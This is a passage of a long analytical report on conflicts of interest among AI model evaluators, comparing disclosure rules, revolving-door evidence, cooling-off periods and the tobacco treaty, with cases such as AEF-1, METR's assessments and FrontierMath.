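The evidence on whether disclosure laws change what doctors prescribe is mixed. Pham-Kanter and colleagues found that earlier laws in Maine and West Virginia had little or no effect. But Guo's team studied Massachusetts's disclosure law by comparing doctors near the state border with doctors just across it, and found that the Massachusetts doctors cut their prescribing in all three classes of drug studied. The fall began before the state had published any data. The researchers took this as a sign that doctors were watching their own behaviour more closely, since nobody else could yet look them up.

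Some people in AI evaluation have given up ties for similar reasons. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, sold all her OpenAI shares to reduce any real or perceived conflict with METR's work, and METR decided to refuse donations from AI company staff. Disclosure may not have prompted either decision, but both ties would have looked bad in a report.

Disclosure can deter an evaluator only from ties it can refuse, such as shares and donations. An evaluator that wants to test unreleased models must depend on the companies for access, so in this respect it is more like the advisers in the coin experiment than those in Sah and Loewenstein's.

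### Can outsiders use declarations to enforce a rule?

In 2004 the World Health Organization published guidelines on using vaccines and antiviral drugs in a flu pandemic, and governments drew on them when deciding whether to stockpile the drugs. In June 2010 Deborah Cohen of the *BMJ* and Philip Carter of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that three scientists who helped prepare the guidelines had taken money from Roche or GlaxoSmithKline, the makers of the two main antivirals, Tamiflu and Relenza. The guidelines didn't mention the payments.

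The scientists had declared their ties in medical journals, which is partly how the reporters pieced the story together. WHO said it collected declarations from its experts, but it hadn't published them with the guidelines. A health minister deciding whether to buy millions of doses would have had to search the journals for each scientist's name.

WHO was even more secretive about the emergency committee that advised its director-general on declaring the 2009 swine flu pandemic. It withheld the members' names until August 2010, saying that anonymity protected them from outside pressure. As a result, nobody outside WHO could check the members for conflicts while the committee was at work.

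In 2011, an independent review led by Harvey Fineberg, an American public health expert, found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions, but it criticised WHO for keeping the names secret and handling conflicts poorly. The ties may not have affected the advice, but they did WHO a great deal of harm, because it had to defend the advice after journalists revealed ties it could have disclosed six years earlier.

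A declaration is easier to enforce when someone else has recorded the same tie. In September 2018 reporters from the *New York Times* and ProPublica compared the American payments database with the journal articles of José Baselga, chief medical officer of the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre in New York. They found that he had left millions of dollars in industry payments out of his declarations, and he resigned within days. The journals had required him to declare the money but had relied on his word.

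AI evaluation has no such database. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the country's AI safety institute, asks evaluators at a minimum to signal any potential conflicts of interest when they report results. But outsiders mostly can't tell whether an evaluator has left something out. AI companies could help by publishing what they pay or give each evaluator, including free use of their models, so that readers could compare this with what the evaluator disclosed.

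Shareholdings are becoming harder to check. While Anthropic was privately owned, it could enforce its ban on evaluators holding its equity by looking for their names in its shareholder list. Now that its shares trade publicly, an evaluator could buy them through a broker without Anthropic noticing.

### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

The most detailed disclosure rules for AI evaluators are in AEF-1, a standard and checklist that the AI Evaluator Forum published on 4 December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The Forum names METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, as early adopters.

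The standard treats control more strictly than other ties. Under clause 2.2, the company whose system is being tested must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Disclosing such control does not satisfy the clause.

Clause 2.3 requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy for their independent evaluations and to follow it. Clause 2.4 requires them to disclose clearly any potential conflicts relevant to a particular evaluation. Under the checklist, this includes disclosing any stake that a competitor of the tested company holds in the evaluator, and whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the tested company or its direct competitors. The rules on personal shareholdings also cover a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant.

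On 3 December 2026, Bak-Coleman published a detailed attack on the AEF-1 standard, which he illustrates with an invented family. A brother and sister start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an organisation to evaluate AI, funded by their father's charity. While he is evaluating the family company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. He worries that a harsh report would lose him the job and any future invitation to evaluate the company, so he writes a kind one. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of this.

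His most convincing criticism concerns the word "simultaneously". An evaluator who left the company last month, or expects to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS* counts interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' disclosure form, which many medical journals use, mostly covers the previous 36 months. A look-back period would be easy to add to AEF-1 and would be a small burden on evaluators, because they would only have to report a past job and would not be disqualified for it.

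A look-back period wouldn't cover a job that an evaluator hopes to get. In METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No" despite one evaluator's job talks with the company. METR reported the talks elsewhere in the same disclosures, but anyone who relied on the checklist alone would have missed the conflict.

The gap in clause 2.2 over competitors, which Anthropic's investment in Goodfire illustrates, is harder to close. The American heart specialists' rule relies on separating discussion from voting. An AI evaluator can't always do that, because the same few people may design the tests, run them and write the conclusions. The nearest equivalent would be to keep anyone with a tie to a competitor out of the final judgment about risk.

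His remaining complaints are about relatives outside the household, friends and colleagues, donors' shares in AI companies, and the hope of future access. Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, had broader disclosure rules for its grant staff. They had to tell their employer, but not the public, about family, romantic partners, close friends, previous employers, mentors and financial supporters wherever these overlapped with their grants, and to update the list every year. Asking evaluators to publish their friendships would be more intrusive, and telling a reviewer outside the organisation might be enough.

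Bak-Coleman may go too far in treating the checklist as the whole standard. The general duty in clause 2.4 covers any relevant potential conflict, and the brother in his story would break it by keeping quiet. But it lets the conflicted person decide what is relevant, which they couldn't do if asked a direct question. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a researcher who consulted for OpenAI and later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation that covered an OpenAI model. Two honest people could disagree about whether the consulting was relevant, and a look-back rule would settle the question.

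He also points out that AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while the medical editors' policy is about one, and that AEF-1 doesn't address the large body of existing research on conflicts of interest. The medical rules have weaknesses too. Baselga's case shows that a journal can have a good question on its form and never check the answer.

The Forum does not appear to have answered him publicly, but people involved in the project contacted him after his first post in November and pointed him to AEF-1, which prompted his second post.

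### How METR and Transluce apply their policies

METR commits to mitigating conflicts of interest where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports. It judges conflicts by what a reasonable outsider would think, which can catch ties that a checklist might omit, such as a close friendship with the head of the team being evaluated.

But METR's staff have to imagine this reasonable person. The experiments suggest that real readers vary widely, since the journal reviewers hardly reacted to conflicts and the doctors reacted strongly. METR's staff also know and trust one another, so a colleague's tie probably looks less serious to them than it would to a stranger. METR could test how outsiders react by showing a few hundred of them the same assessment with and without the list of conflicts, and asking how much they trust it.

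METR's disclosures can be very direct. Its September 2026 summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model, opens with a "note on independence" (METR, 2026). METR worked without pay and wrote the first draft, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final version. Most of the evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran a few tests of its own over ten business days.

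The note discloses that Anthropic could change the wording, but not whether it did. Changed and unchanged wording deserve very different levels of trust. METR could have said how much Anthropic had changed, or published its first draft with any confidential parts removed. It gave more detail in its October assessment, for which it had the right to reveal whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to the findings.

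Transluce discloses its funding from developers and also refuses any money that would give a funder editorial control or rule out a line of research. It accepts money from developers and their employees, including payment for evaluations, though it had not carried out any paid evaluations by November 2026. It must publish each year the share of its revenue that comes from these sources. With each set of findings about a system, it also discloses whether the developer, its immediate competitors or their employees have given it money.

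Transluce's annual figure counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave the money. It would leave out someone who left Anthropic with a fortune in shares and donated a month later, although their wealth would still depend on Anthropic. It would also leave out an investor in Anthropic who had never worked there. A more useful figure would cover everyone whose wealth is mostly in AI company shares, if Transluce could persuade its donors to share that information.

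Transluce requires people who carry out or oversee evaluations for public accountability to report potential conflicts. It automatically takes them off an evaluation if they work for the developer or have a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse, partner or dependant. It handles other ties case by case. The table compares how three sets of rules would treat someone evaluating company A.

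| The evaluator's tie to company A | AEF-1 checklist | Transluce | Open Philanthropy's list for grant staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works there now | Specific question | Automatic recusal | General duty to disclose |
| Left eight months ago, owns no shares | General duty to disclose | Report, then case by case | Named on the list |
| Spouse owns a large stake | Specific question | Automatic recusal | Named on the list |
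| Sister owns a large stake | General duty to disclose | Report, then case by case | Named on the list |
| Close friend works there | General duty to disclose | Report, then case by case | Named on the list |
| Is discussing a job there | General duty to disclose | Report, then case by case | General duty to disclose |

None of the three mentions job discussions with the company, which give an evaluator a more immediate reason to please it than a job that ended eight months ago.

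Apollo Research relies less on disclosure. Under the published points of its policy, it won't take grants or investments, outside its evaluation contracts, from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation. Those points don't include a promise to publish the conflicts it finds. Readers correct poorly for declared conflicts, so removing the conflicted person probably protects the finding better than disclosure does. But outsiders have to trust Apollo to apply the rule, since they can't see when it has done so.

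### FrontierMath and the cost of late disclosure

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write its problems, and the best AI models at the time could solve fewer than 2% of them. The paper introducing the test didn't mention OpenAI.

On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Epoch AI updated the paper at around the same time, adding a line that thanked OpenAI for its support but didn't disclose that OpenAI could see most of the problems and their solutions. That access mattered more than the money, because a company that has the answers to a test can train its model on them or use them to choose the version that scores best.

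The arrangement attracted wide attention in January 2025, when a contractor for Epoch AI wrote online that many of the mathematicians hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six major contributors had told her they hadn't known about OpenAI's access to the problems. Most weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known. Earlier disclosure might have changed who worked on the test, as well as how people interpreted the score.

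Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's leaders, admitted that the organisation should have been more open and should have negotiated harder over the secrecy terms so that it could tell contributors. Epoch AI then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch AI was holding back to check scores independently.

Held-back problems allow a check that disclosure alone can't provide. If a company has trained its model on the problems it knows, the model should do noticeably better on those than on the ones it doesn't. But 50 problems are not many. Suppose a model's true ability is to solve 25% of both sets, and the sets are equally hard. Luck alone would produce a difference between its two scores with a standard error of

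√(0.25 × 0.75 / 250 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 0.067

or 6.7 percentage points. The score on the known problems would have to be about 13 points higher (roughly two standard errors) before an outsider could be reasonably confident that something was wrong. The check would expose wholesale copying of the answers but could easily miss a smaller advantage.

Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10%. The public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably let its model use more computing power, and Epoch AI used a newer set of problems, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. Still, anyone who relied on the December figure would have expected far more from the product OpenAI released.

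When Epoch AI added a harder level to FrontierMath later in 2025, it disclosed OpenAI's funding and access from the start. OpenAI received 28 of the 48 unpublished problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20. The withheld share is larger than before, but it contains fewer problems, so comparing a model's scores on the two sets is a less sensitive check. For a model that solves a quarter of the problems, the gap between the two scores would now have to reach about 25 points to be distinguishable from chance.

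## Do secondments and job moves bring expertise or bias?

An evaluator can sell shares in an AI company, but ruling out a future job there is much harder. Patent examiners, credit analysts and bank supervisors are in the same position. Some later join firms whose work they have judged, so economists can check how they treated those firms beforehand.

One prediction is that people who want a job go easy on a possible employer. *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) quotes Barney Frank, who chaired the US House committee on finance during the 2008 crisis. Frank thought it went against human nature for credit analysts to criticise a company and then hope it would hire them.

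The opposite prediction is that people who hope to be hired will do rigorous work, because employers want skilled people and an analyst who keeps missing problems looks unskilled. In one version of this argument, regulators gain from making the rules stricter or more complicated, because companies will then pay more for someone who understands the rules.

### Patents, credit ratings and court cases

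*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) provides the best evidence of leniency, using more than a million applications to the US Patent and Trademark Office. Many of the office's examiners leave to join law firms that file applications for inventors. Within each specialist unit, applications are assigned to examiners more or less at random, so an examiner can't help a firm by picking its easiest cases.

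Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. An examiner who normally grants 60 of every 100 applications would grant about 68 to 71 of every 100 from a future employer. The result held after adjusting for each examiner's overall generosity and each firm's success rate.

Examiners may have liked the firms they went on to join, so Tabakovic and Wollmann also looked at firms that might have hired them but didn't. Examiners' grant rates were 6.2% to 11% higher for other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer. Examiners who later left were also more generous to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working, while those who stayed at the office were not. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring and weaker in recessions, which is hard to explain by friendship or taste.

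The extra patents also seem to have been worse, since later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often than expected. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that a tacit understanding would produce the same patterns in the data as an explicit deal.

Credit analysts show a smaller effect. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, compared the ratings that departing analysts gave their future employers with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they changed jobs, but not those of other companies. Tabakovic and Wollmann put the increase at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation.

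Elisabeth Kempf found evidence for both predictions among Moody's analysts who rated securitised debt, which is made by bundling loans and selling shares in the bundle. Analysts who later moved to investment banks were more accurate on average than colleagues rating similar securities at the same time. But they were no more accurate than their colleagues on the small group of securities that their future employers had underwritten. According to ProMarket, their accuracy on these securities began to decline in their last year at Moody's. *The Revolving-Door of Sell-Side Analysts* (2014) also found that analysts who recommend shares tilted their forecasts towards their future employers in the year before they moved.

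Government lawyers seem to behave differently. In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan and colleagues followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, through 284 accounting cases. Those who later joined private firms that defend companies against the SEC had generally been tougher. Their cases recovered a larger share of investors' losses and more often led to criminal proceedings or named the chief executive as a defendant. Lawyers based in Washington showed some signs of leniency, and the researchers could not rule it out elsewhere.

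The evidence from banking also favours the skill explanation, but less directly. *The revolving door and worker flows in banking regulation* (2014), by David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, used a large collection of online CVs to track moves between American regulators and the private sector. More regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense, whereas one would expect the reverse if banks had been rewarding leniency. But the study compared whole states over time and did not observe how individuals treated their future employers, so it could have missed an examiner who was strict with most banks and lenient with one.

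### Why the results differ

The studies used different methods, but the jobs themselves also differed in ways that help explain the results.

| Job | Who could correct a lenient decision | What the future employer wanted from the case |
|---|---|---|
| Patent examiner | A busy supervisor who rarely objected | A patent for its client |
| Credit analyst | Investors, once the company's finances became clearer | A high rating for itself |
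| Analyst of securitised debt | Investors, once the loans performed well or badly | A high rating for securities it was selling |
| SEC lawyer | Judges, senior officials and the public | Often nothing, because another firm was defending the company |

Patent examiners had wide discretion. Supervisors had to approve junior examiners' decisions, but they also had their own cases and were responsible for their unit's output. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe their approval as mostly a "rubber stamp". Examiners also knew which law firm was handling each application, because the firm's name and address were on the cover sheet of every letter they sent.

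An SEC lawyer works in a more public setting. More importantly, a law firm that defends companies against the SEC isn't usually under investigation itself. Leniency would please the defendant more than it would please such a firm as a future employer, because the firm earns money from clients who are afraid of the SEC and has good reason to hire a lawyer who has frightened them.

AI evaluators look more like patent examiners. They have a lot of discretion, few people outside the company can check their evidence, and they judge companies that might hire them. But the skill explanation may apply too. A company's safety team would want to hire someone good at finding dangerous behaviour, and an evaluator could impress it by discovering a flaw its own staff had missed.

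But an evaluator could privately give the company an excellent technical report and then slightly understate the danger in public. Kempf's results fit this possibility, since her analysts were skilled but lost their advantage where their future employers had money at stake. If AI evaluators behave the same way, the bias is more likely to appear in the overall judgment of risk than in the test results.

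### When the next employer is already known

A patent examiner can only guess which firm will hire them, but someone on secondment from an AI company usually has a job there to return to. The company may still be paying their salary.

Secondees can do harm even if their advice is good. In 2013 the Public Accounts Committee, a group of British MPs who examine public spending, reported that Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC had lent staff to the Treasury to help draft tax law. The staff returned to firms that advised clients on how to pay less tax under the same law. KPMG staff had advised on the "patent box", which taxes profits from patents at a lower rate, and the firm later produced a brochure offering to help clients benefit from it.

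The accountancy firms replied that their people gave technical advice and officials decided policy. The committee did not show that a secondee had planted a loophole. But the firms gained early and detailed knowledge of the rules, and the committee thought the conflict of interest was obvious.

The government wanted the secondees because it was short of experts. The committee heard that the tax authority had about 65 specialists in transfer pricing (how multinationals set prices between their own subsidiaries), while the four firms had about 250. An AI safety institute has a similar problem. It could learn a lot from a company engineer who knows how developers train their models. But the engineer would also see which tests the institute planned to run, and perhaps competitors' confidential information, and would take that knowledge back to the company.

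WHO decided this risk was too great. The framework that limits its income from companies also bars it from accepting their secondees. WHO may still take secondees from charities, foundations and universities for up to two years if it needs their technical skills, but it may not put them in managerial or sensitive posts.

WHO's rule allows it to employ people who used to work in industry, because someone who has resigned from a company no longer has a job waiting there. An AI safety institute could adopt the same rule and still hire engineers from AI companies. It would lose those who are willing to help the government for a year but not to give up their jobs, and AI jobs pay so well that there may be many such people.

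### Rules on job talks and later jobs

American criminal law bars officials from knowingly working on a matter that could affect the finances of a company where they are negotiating a job. The same law covers their own investments and those of a spouse or minor child. Breaking it carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the violation is wilful. An agency can grant a waiver for a small interest.

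In 2002 Darleen Druyun, a senior official who bought aircraft for the US Air Force, discussed a job with Boeing while negotiating with it over a tanker contract worth more than $20 billion. She pleaded guilty in 2004 and went to prison for nine months. She first said the job talks had not influenced her decisions, but later admitted she had agreed to a higher price than she thought right, partly as a parting gift to Boeing.

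American law is looser about what officials do after they leave. They may usually take a job at any company, but if they personally handled a specific matter involving that company in office, they may never represent it to the government on that matter. Shorter bans cover other contacts. These rules mainly address the risk that companies hire former officials for their connections, which can be valuable. Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found in 2012 that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when the senator left office.

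Bank supervision has a rule much closer to what embedded evaluators might need. Anyone who has been the senior examiner of a particular American bank for at least two of their last twelve months in the job may not work for that bank for a year after leaving, but may join a different bank immediately. Nuclear regulators move resident inspectors between plants for a related reason, but rotation does more to limit friendships at the plant than hopes of a later career in the industry.

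Britain relies mostly on advice and permission to regulate these moves. Its business appointment rules can delay a civil servant's move to a company, or attach conditions to it, for up to two years after they leave. Departments handle most of these cases. Until the government closed it in October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments advised ministers and the most senior officials, but it could not punish anyone who ignored its advice. The Civil Service Commission took over the cases of senior officials, and the prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards those of former ministers. Ministers who seriously break the rules may now have to give up their severance pay.

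One of the old committee's last cases involved AI. In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to let British officials test their models before release, according to TIME. Sunak turned the team that did the testing into Britain's AI safety institute. In October 2025 the committee published advice allowing him to take part-time jobs as an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, on conditions that included not lobbying the government for the companies until two years after he had left office. Sunak said he would give his pay to charity.

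The conditions could prevent Sunak from using his government contacts on Anthropic's behalf, but they could not affect decisions he had already made as prime minister. There is no sign that he was considering a job with Anthropic in 2023. However, officials now know that helping to set up AI oversight can lead to work at an AI company.

### Moves into and out of AI oversight

When Ian Hogarth took charge of the British team in June 2023, he had invested in dozens of AI start-ups, including Anthropic. He had also just published an essay urging companies to slow their race towards what he called "God-like AI". The government said he would sell his personal holdings in companies that built large general-purpose models or made safety tools for them.

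Selling the shares removed the most obvious conflict, and it probably cost Hogarth a lot of money, because Anthropic's value has risen greatly since 2023. The sale did less to address his interest in Plural, the venture capital firm he co-founded, whose investments include Helsing, a maker of military AI. A venture capital partner may gain from new investments at any time, so selling existing shares has to be combined with recusal from decisions about companies the firm has invested in or might invest in.

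Hogarth's history also explains why the government wanted him. He understood the companies and could persuade good researchers to join. Without people like Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the institute would have had to rely even more on the companies to explain their own models.

People have also moved from institutes to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, led it when it signed access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. She left in February 2025 and soon joined Anthropic to run its work on socially useful applications of AI. American law allowed the move, though it probably bars her from ever representing Anthropic to the government over its agreement with the institute. Nothing suggests that Kelly favored the company while she was director, but a rule like the one for bank examiners could have made her wait a year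 before joining it, if the rule covered agency heads.

Paul Christiano ran a research team at OpenAI, founded the research group from which METR emerged, and became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) announced that he was returning to the company to join its nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee.

Christiano's statement said that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He does not seem to have been trying to flatter his new colleagues. Few people know as much about both testing and training AI models, and a long ban would have kept that knowledge off a committee meant to restrain the company. It would be reasonable to treat a job overseeing safety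 differently from a job selling models, although a company could put "safety" in almost any job title.

Past work for a company can also be a political liability. Collin Burns left as head of the US institute in April 2026, less than a week after his appointment (Сизов, 2026, *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*). The *Washington Post* reported that the Trump administration had pushed him out because he used to work at Anthropic, with which it was in a dispute. His successor, Chris Fall, came from government science. He resigned after three months, which left the agency without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

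A published rule might have helped in Burns's case. If it had barred him from decisions about Anthropic for a year or two, he could have led the rest of the institute's work, and it would have been easier to tell whether the objection to him was about bias or politics.

Neither institute appears to have published its own rules on secondments from AI companies. Their staff come under the general rules for civil servants. In the United States, the main scheme for lending outside experts to federal agencies covers universities, state governments and some nonprofits, but not commercial companies. But the US institute's parent agency also hosts guest researchers from industry, so this exclusion is not a ban like WHO's.

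### The job talks at METR

None of these laws applied to METR, which disclosed that one of its assessors had been in job talks with Anthropic during the October 2026 assessment. An American official in the same position would have had to stop work on the assessment or get a waiver if the report could affect Anthropic's finances. That seems likely, because METR published it shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

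The assessment also left a lot to individual judgment. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Someone hoping to work at Anthropic could, in good faith, prefer the more comforting interpretation. The report's other contributors may well have corrected any such tendency, but readers can't check whether they did.

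Evidence on credit analysts suggests that disclosure was not enough to prevent bias. Analysts inflated ratings for the company they were about to join, and their work on its securities got worse shortly before they left. This kind of bias is the easiest to prevent, because an evaluator knows when job talks have started. Anthropic says its evaluators should not own equity in the company, and a job offer there would normally include shares. Apollo Research already recuses anyone with a financial interest in the company under evaluation. Treating job talks as a financial interest, as American law does, would be a small step for evaluators.

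Past jobs are a less serious problem. Bak-Coleman points out that Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which evaluated OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist covers only current jobs and didn't mention his recent one. But Cunningham had no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI. In December 2025 *Wired* reported that he had left after warning colleagues that his research team was turning into an advocacy arm for the company. Former employees may resent a company as easily as feel loyal to it, so readers should know about the job, but it would be hard to justify keeping every former employee off an evaluation.

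### What a cooling-off period would cost

Recusal during job talks would not stop an evaluator from being lenient with a company that might hire them later. Patent examiners favoured nearby firms that never hired them, which suggests that the hope of a job can be enough to bias their decisions. A cooling-off period is meant to weaken that incentive.

Pay makes the hope of a later industry job unusually valuable in AI. METR's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Research* offered $250,000 to $450,000 a year. Ordinary American federal salaries stop at a little under $200,000, and Britain's institute has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. By comparison, a patent examiner with two years' experience earns around $75,000 to $104,000, and a newly qualified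 patent attorney can earn up to $160,000.

Suppose an evaluator earns $350,000 a year and would like to spend the next four years at an AI company that would pay them $1 million a year. The move would be worth 4 × $650,000, or $2.6 million. If a gentle report raised their chance of an offer by five percentage points, the report would be worth $130,000 to them on average. A one-year cooling-off period would remove one of the four years at the higher salary and reduce that figure to $97,500, and a two-year period would reduce it to $65,000. These numbers are invented, apart from the evaluator's salary, which is based on METR's pay range, but they show that a short delay removes only part of the temptation when the pay gap is this large.

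The same delay could put people off evaluation. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against using their results to justify cooling-off periods, because a ban might discourage talented people from becoming examiners. Those who do join might also work less hard if they can no longer hope to impress a future employer. The risk is greater in AI, where evaluators already struggle to compete for staff. An evaluator could pay people during the ban, as some investment firms do, but METR would need $1.4 million a year to pay four leavers $350,000 each.

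A ban limited to one company, like the bank examiners' rule, would be less burdensome than a broader one. An examiner barred from one American bank could still work for thousands of others. But AI has only a handful of leading companies, so an evaluator who had recently tested models from three of them would have few left to join. The burden would be lighter if the ban covered only people who led an assessment or decided its conclusions, not those who ran individual tests.

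Credit rating agencies follow another kind of rule, which leaves analysts free to change jobs. Since 2010, American law has required that when an analyst joins a company they helped to rate, the agency must check whether the conflict influenced ratings from the analyst's last year and revise them if it did. An analyst who expects this review has less reason to rate generously, even before any job talks begin.

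AI evaluators could do the same when a colleague leaves for a company that they recently assessed. The reviewers should preferably come from another organisation, because the leaver's old colleagues may be thinking about similar jobs. They would also need the original evidence, much of which stays on the company's computers, so the evaluator would have to get the company's agreement to a second review before the first assessment began.

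## Does excluding industry work? The record of the tobacco treaty

Cooling-off periods and recusals let people with industry ties take part in oversight once they have cut or paused those ties. The global tobacco treaty is stricter. It requires governments to protect health policy from the tobacco industry, and its guidelines recommend keeping the industry's money and employees out of policymaking altogether. More than 180 countries have joined, making it the largest trial so far of the separation that some critics want for AI.

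### What the company archives showed

American lawsuits in the 1990s forced cigarette makers to release millions of pages of internal papers. In 1999 an internal WHO report suggested that the papers contained evidence that the companies had interfered with WHO. WHO's director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, asked four outside experts under Thomas Zeltner, a Swiss health official, to investigate. Their report, *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (WHO, 2000), concluded that tobacco companies had tried for years to subvert WHO's work on smoking, mostly in secret.

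Philip Morris executives drew up the broadest plan at a meeting in Boca Raton, Florida, in November 1988. They listed 26 threats to the business and put WHO's tobacco programme first. To weaken it, the company used its food subsidiaries, business associations and institutes that looked independent. The industry also funded and directed an international association of tobacco growers, which helped to persuade poorer countries that smoking was a concern for rich countries. Delegates from those poorer countries could then make the industry's case at the United Nations.

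Some people worked for both the tobacco industry and WHO. Company papers indicate, for example, that an American lawyer billed British American Tobacco a monthly fee while he sat on a committee of WHO's regional office for the Americas. A 1991 company document credited him with getting tobacco off the office's list of priorities for that year. He denied working for the industry, and an official at the office said he had no influence over its tobacco policy. The archives are good evidence of what the companies planned and paid for, but weaker evidence of whether it worked, because consultants and staff had reason to exaggerate their achievements to the people paying them.

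WHO's cancer agency began a study of second-hand smoke in 1988, and from 1993 Philip Morris led a multi-million-dollar campaign to delay it, soften its wording and limit its effect on the law. Outside scientists, many of whom hid their industry ties, approached the investigators and obtained confidential details, including early results. But Zeltner's team concluded that none of this appeared to have altered the findings.

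The companies had much more success with the press. The study, published in 1998, estimated that living with a smoker raised a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by 16%. The result was not statistically significant on its own, because the 95% confidence interval ran from a 7% reduction to a 44% increase. Industry representatives got journalists around the world to report that the study had found no risk, which no firewall around the scientists could have prevented.

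Philip Morris and British American Tobacco rejected the report's accusations and said it misrepresented their past activities, according to NNBW's *U.N. study denounces tobacco industry campaign against smoking curbs*. Zeltner's team predicted that the companies would next try to weaken the tobacco treaty that WHO's members were about to negotiate.

### What Article 5.3 asks of a ministry

WHO's members adopted the treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, in 2003. Under Article 5.3, when governments set or carry out tobacco policies, they must "protect these policies from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". They must do so "in accordance with national law", which leaves them considerable discretion.

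In 2008 the member countries agreed on more detailed advice, WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*. The first principle is that the interests of tobacco companies conflict with public health in a way that is "fundamental and irreconcilable". The other three are that governments should be open and accountable in their dealings with the industry, require the same openness from it, and give it no incentives to do business, because its products are lethal.

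Eight recommendations follow. Governments should:

1. teach officials and the public how the industry interferes;
2. limit contact with it and make any contact public;
3. refuse partnerships and unenforceable agreements;
4. keep officials free of conflicts of interest;
5. make companies supply accurate information;
6. restrict the good works that companies use to improve their image;
7. give the industry no preferential treatment;
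8. treat state-owned tobacco companies like any others.

Suppose a cigarette manufacturer asks a health ministry for a meeting about a draft law on flavoured products. The officials should first consider whether they need the meeting to regulate tobacco. If the company only wants to argue that the law will lead to job losses, the officials can decline. If they need to know how its factories add flavourings, they can hold the meeting in public or, if that isn't possible, publish a record of it.

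At the meeting, officials can accept the information they asked for. They should turn down the company's own draft of the law, its offer of a voluntary code in place of a law, its money for a schools campaign and any gifts. The company should face a penalty if its information is false. An official who plans to join the industry after leaving government should tell the ministry. No industry employee may sit on the committee that sets the policy.

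The tobacco treaty's guidelines exclude companies from decisions but allow some contact, and they require companies to report their production, revenue and lobbying. The Philippines Department of Health applied the same approach to its own agencies and regional offices in *Protection of the Department of Health* (2010). A finance ministry should handle a meeting about tobacco tax in the same way, because the guidelines cover every branch of government that affects tobacco policy.

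### How far governments have followed it

Few governments have put the whole scheme into practice. *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making* (Fooks, Smith and colleagues, 2017) checked the laws, codes and reports of 155 countries against 24 of the guidelines' detailed recommendations. The countries had implemented 16% of them, or fewer than four each on average, even with partial action counted as full implementation. Only eight had implemented more than half.

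Most of the measures counted were general rules on gifts, party funding or officials' outside interests that had nothing to do with the treaty. Rules written for tobacco usually applied only to the health ministry. In 2010, for example, Latvia barred the industry from its committee on smoking, while someone with reported links to Philip Morris worked on tax policy in the finance ministry. Only seven countries required officials to disclose plans to take a job in the industry.

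The true figures may be somewhat higher. Fooks and colleagues relied on public documents and on countries' own reports, which were often poor, and they got only 15 replies when they wrote to 104 governments. They may have missed informal habits, such as a ministry never agreeing to meetings. Their data also stop in January 2015. More importantly, they measured rules rather than results, so they cannot say whether the countries with the most rules had the least industry influence. Their findings suggest that full exclusion has rarely been properly tried, but do not show that it fails.

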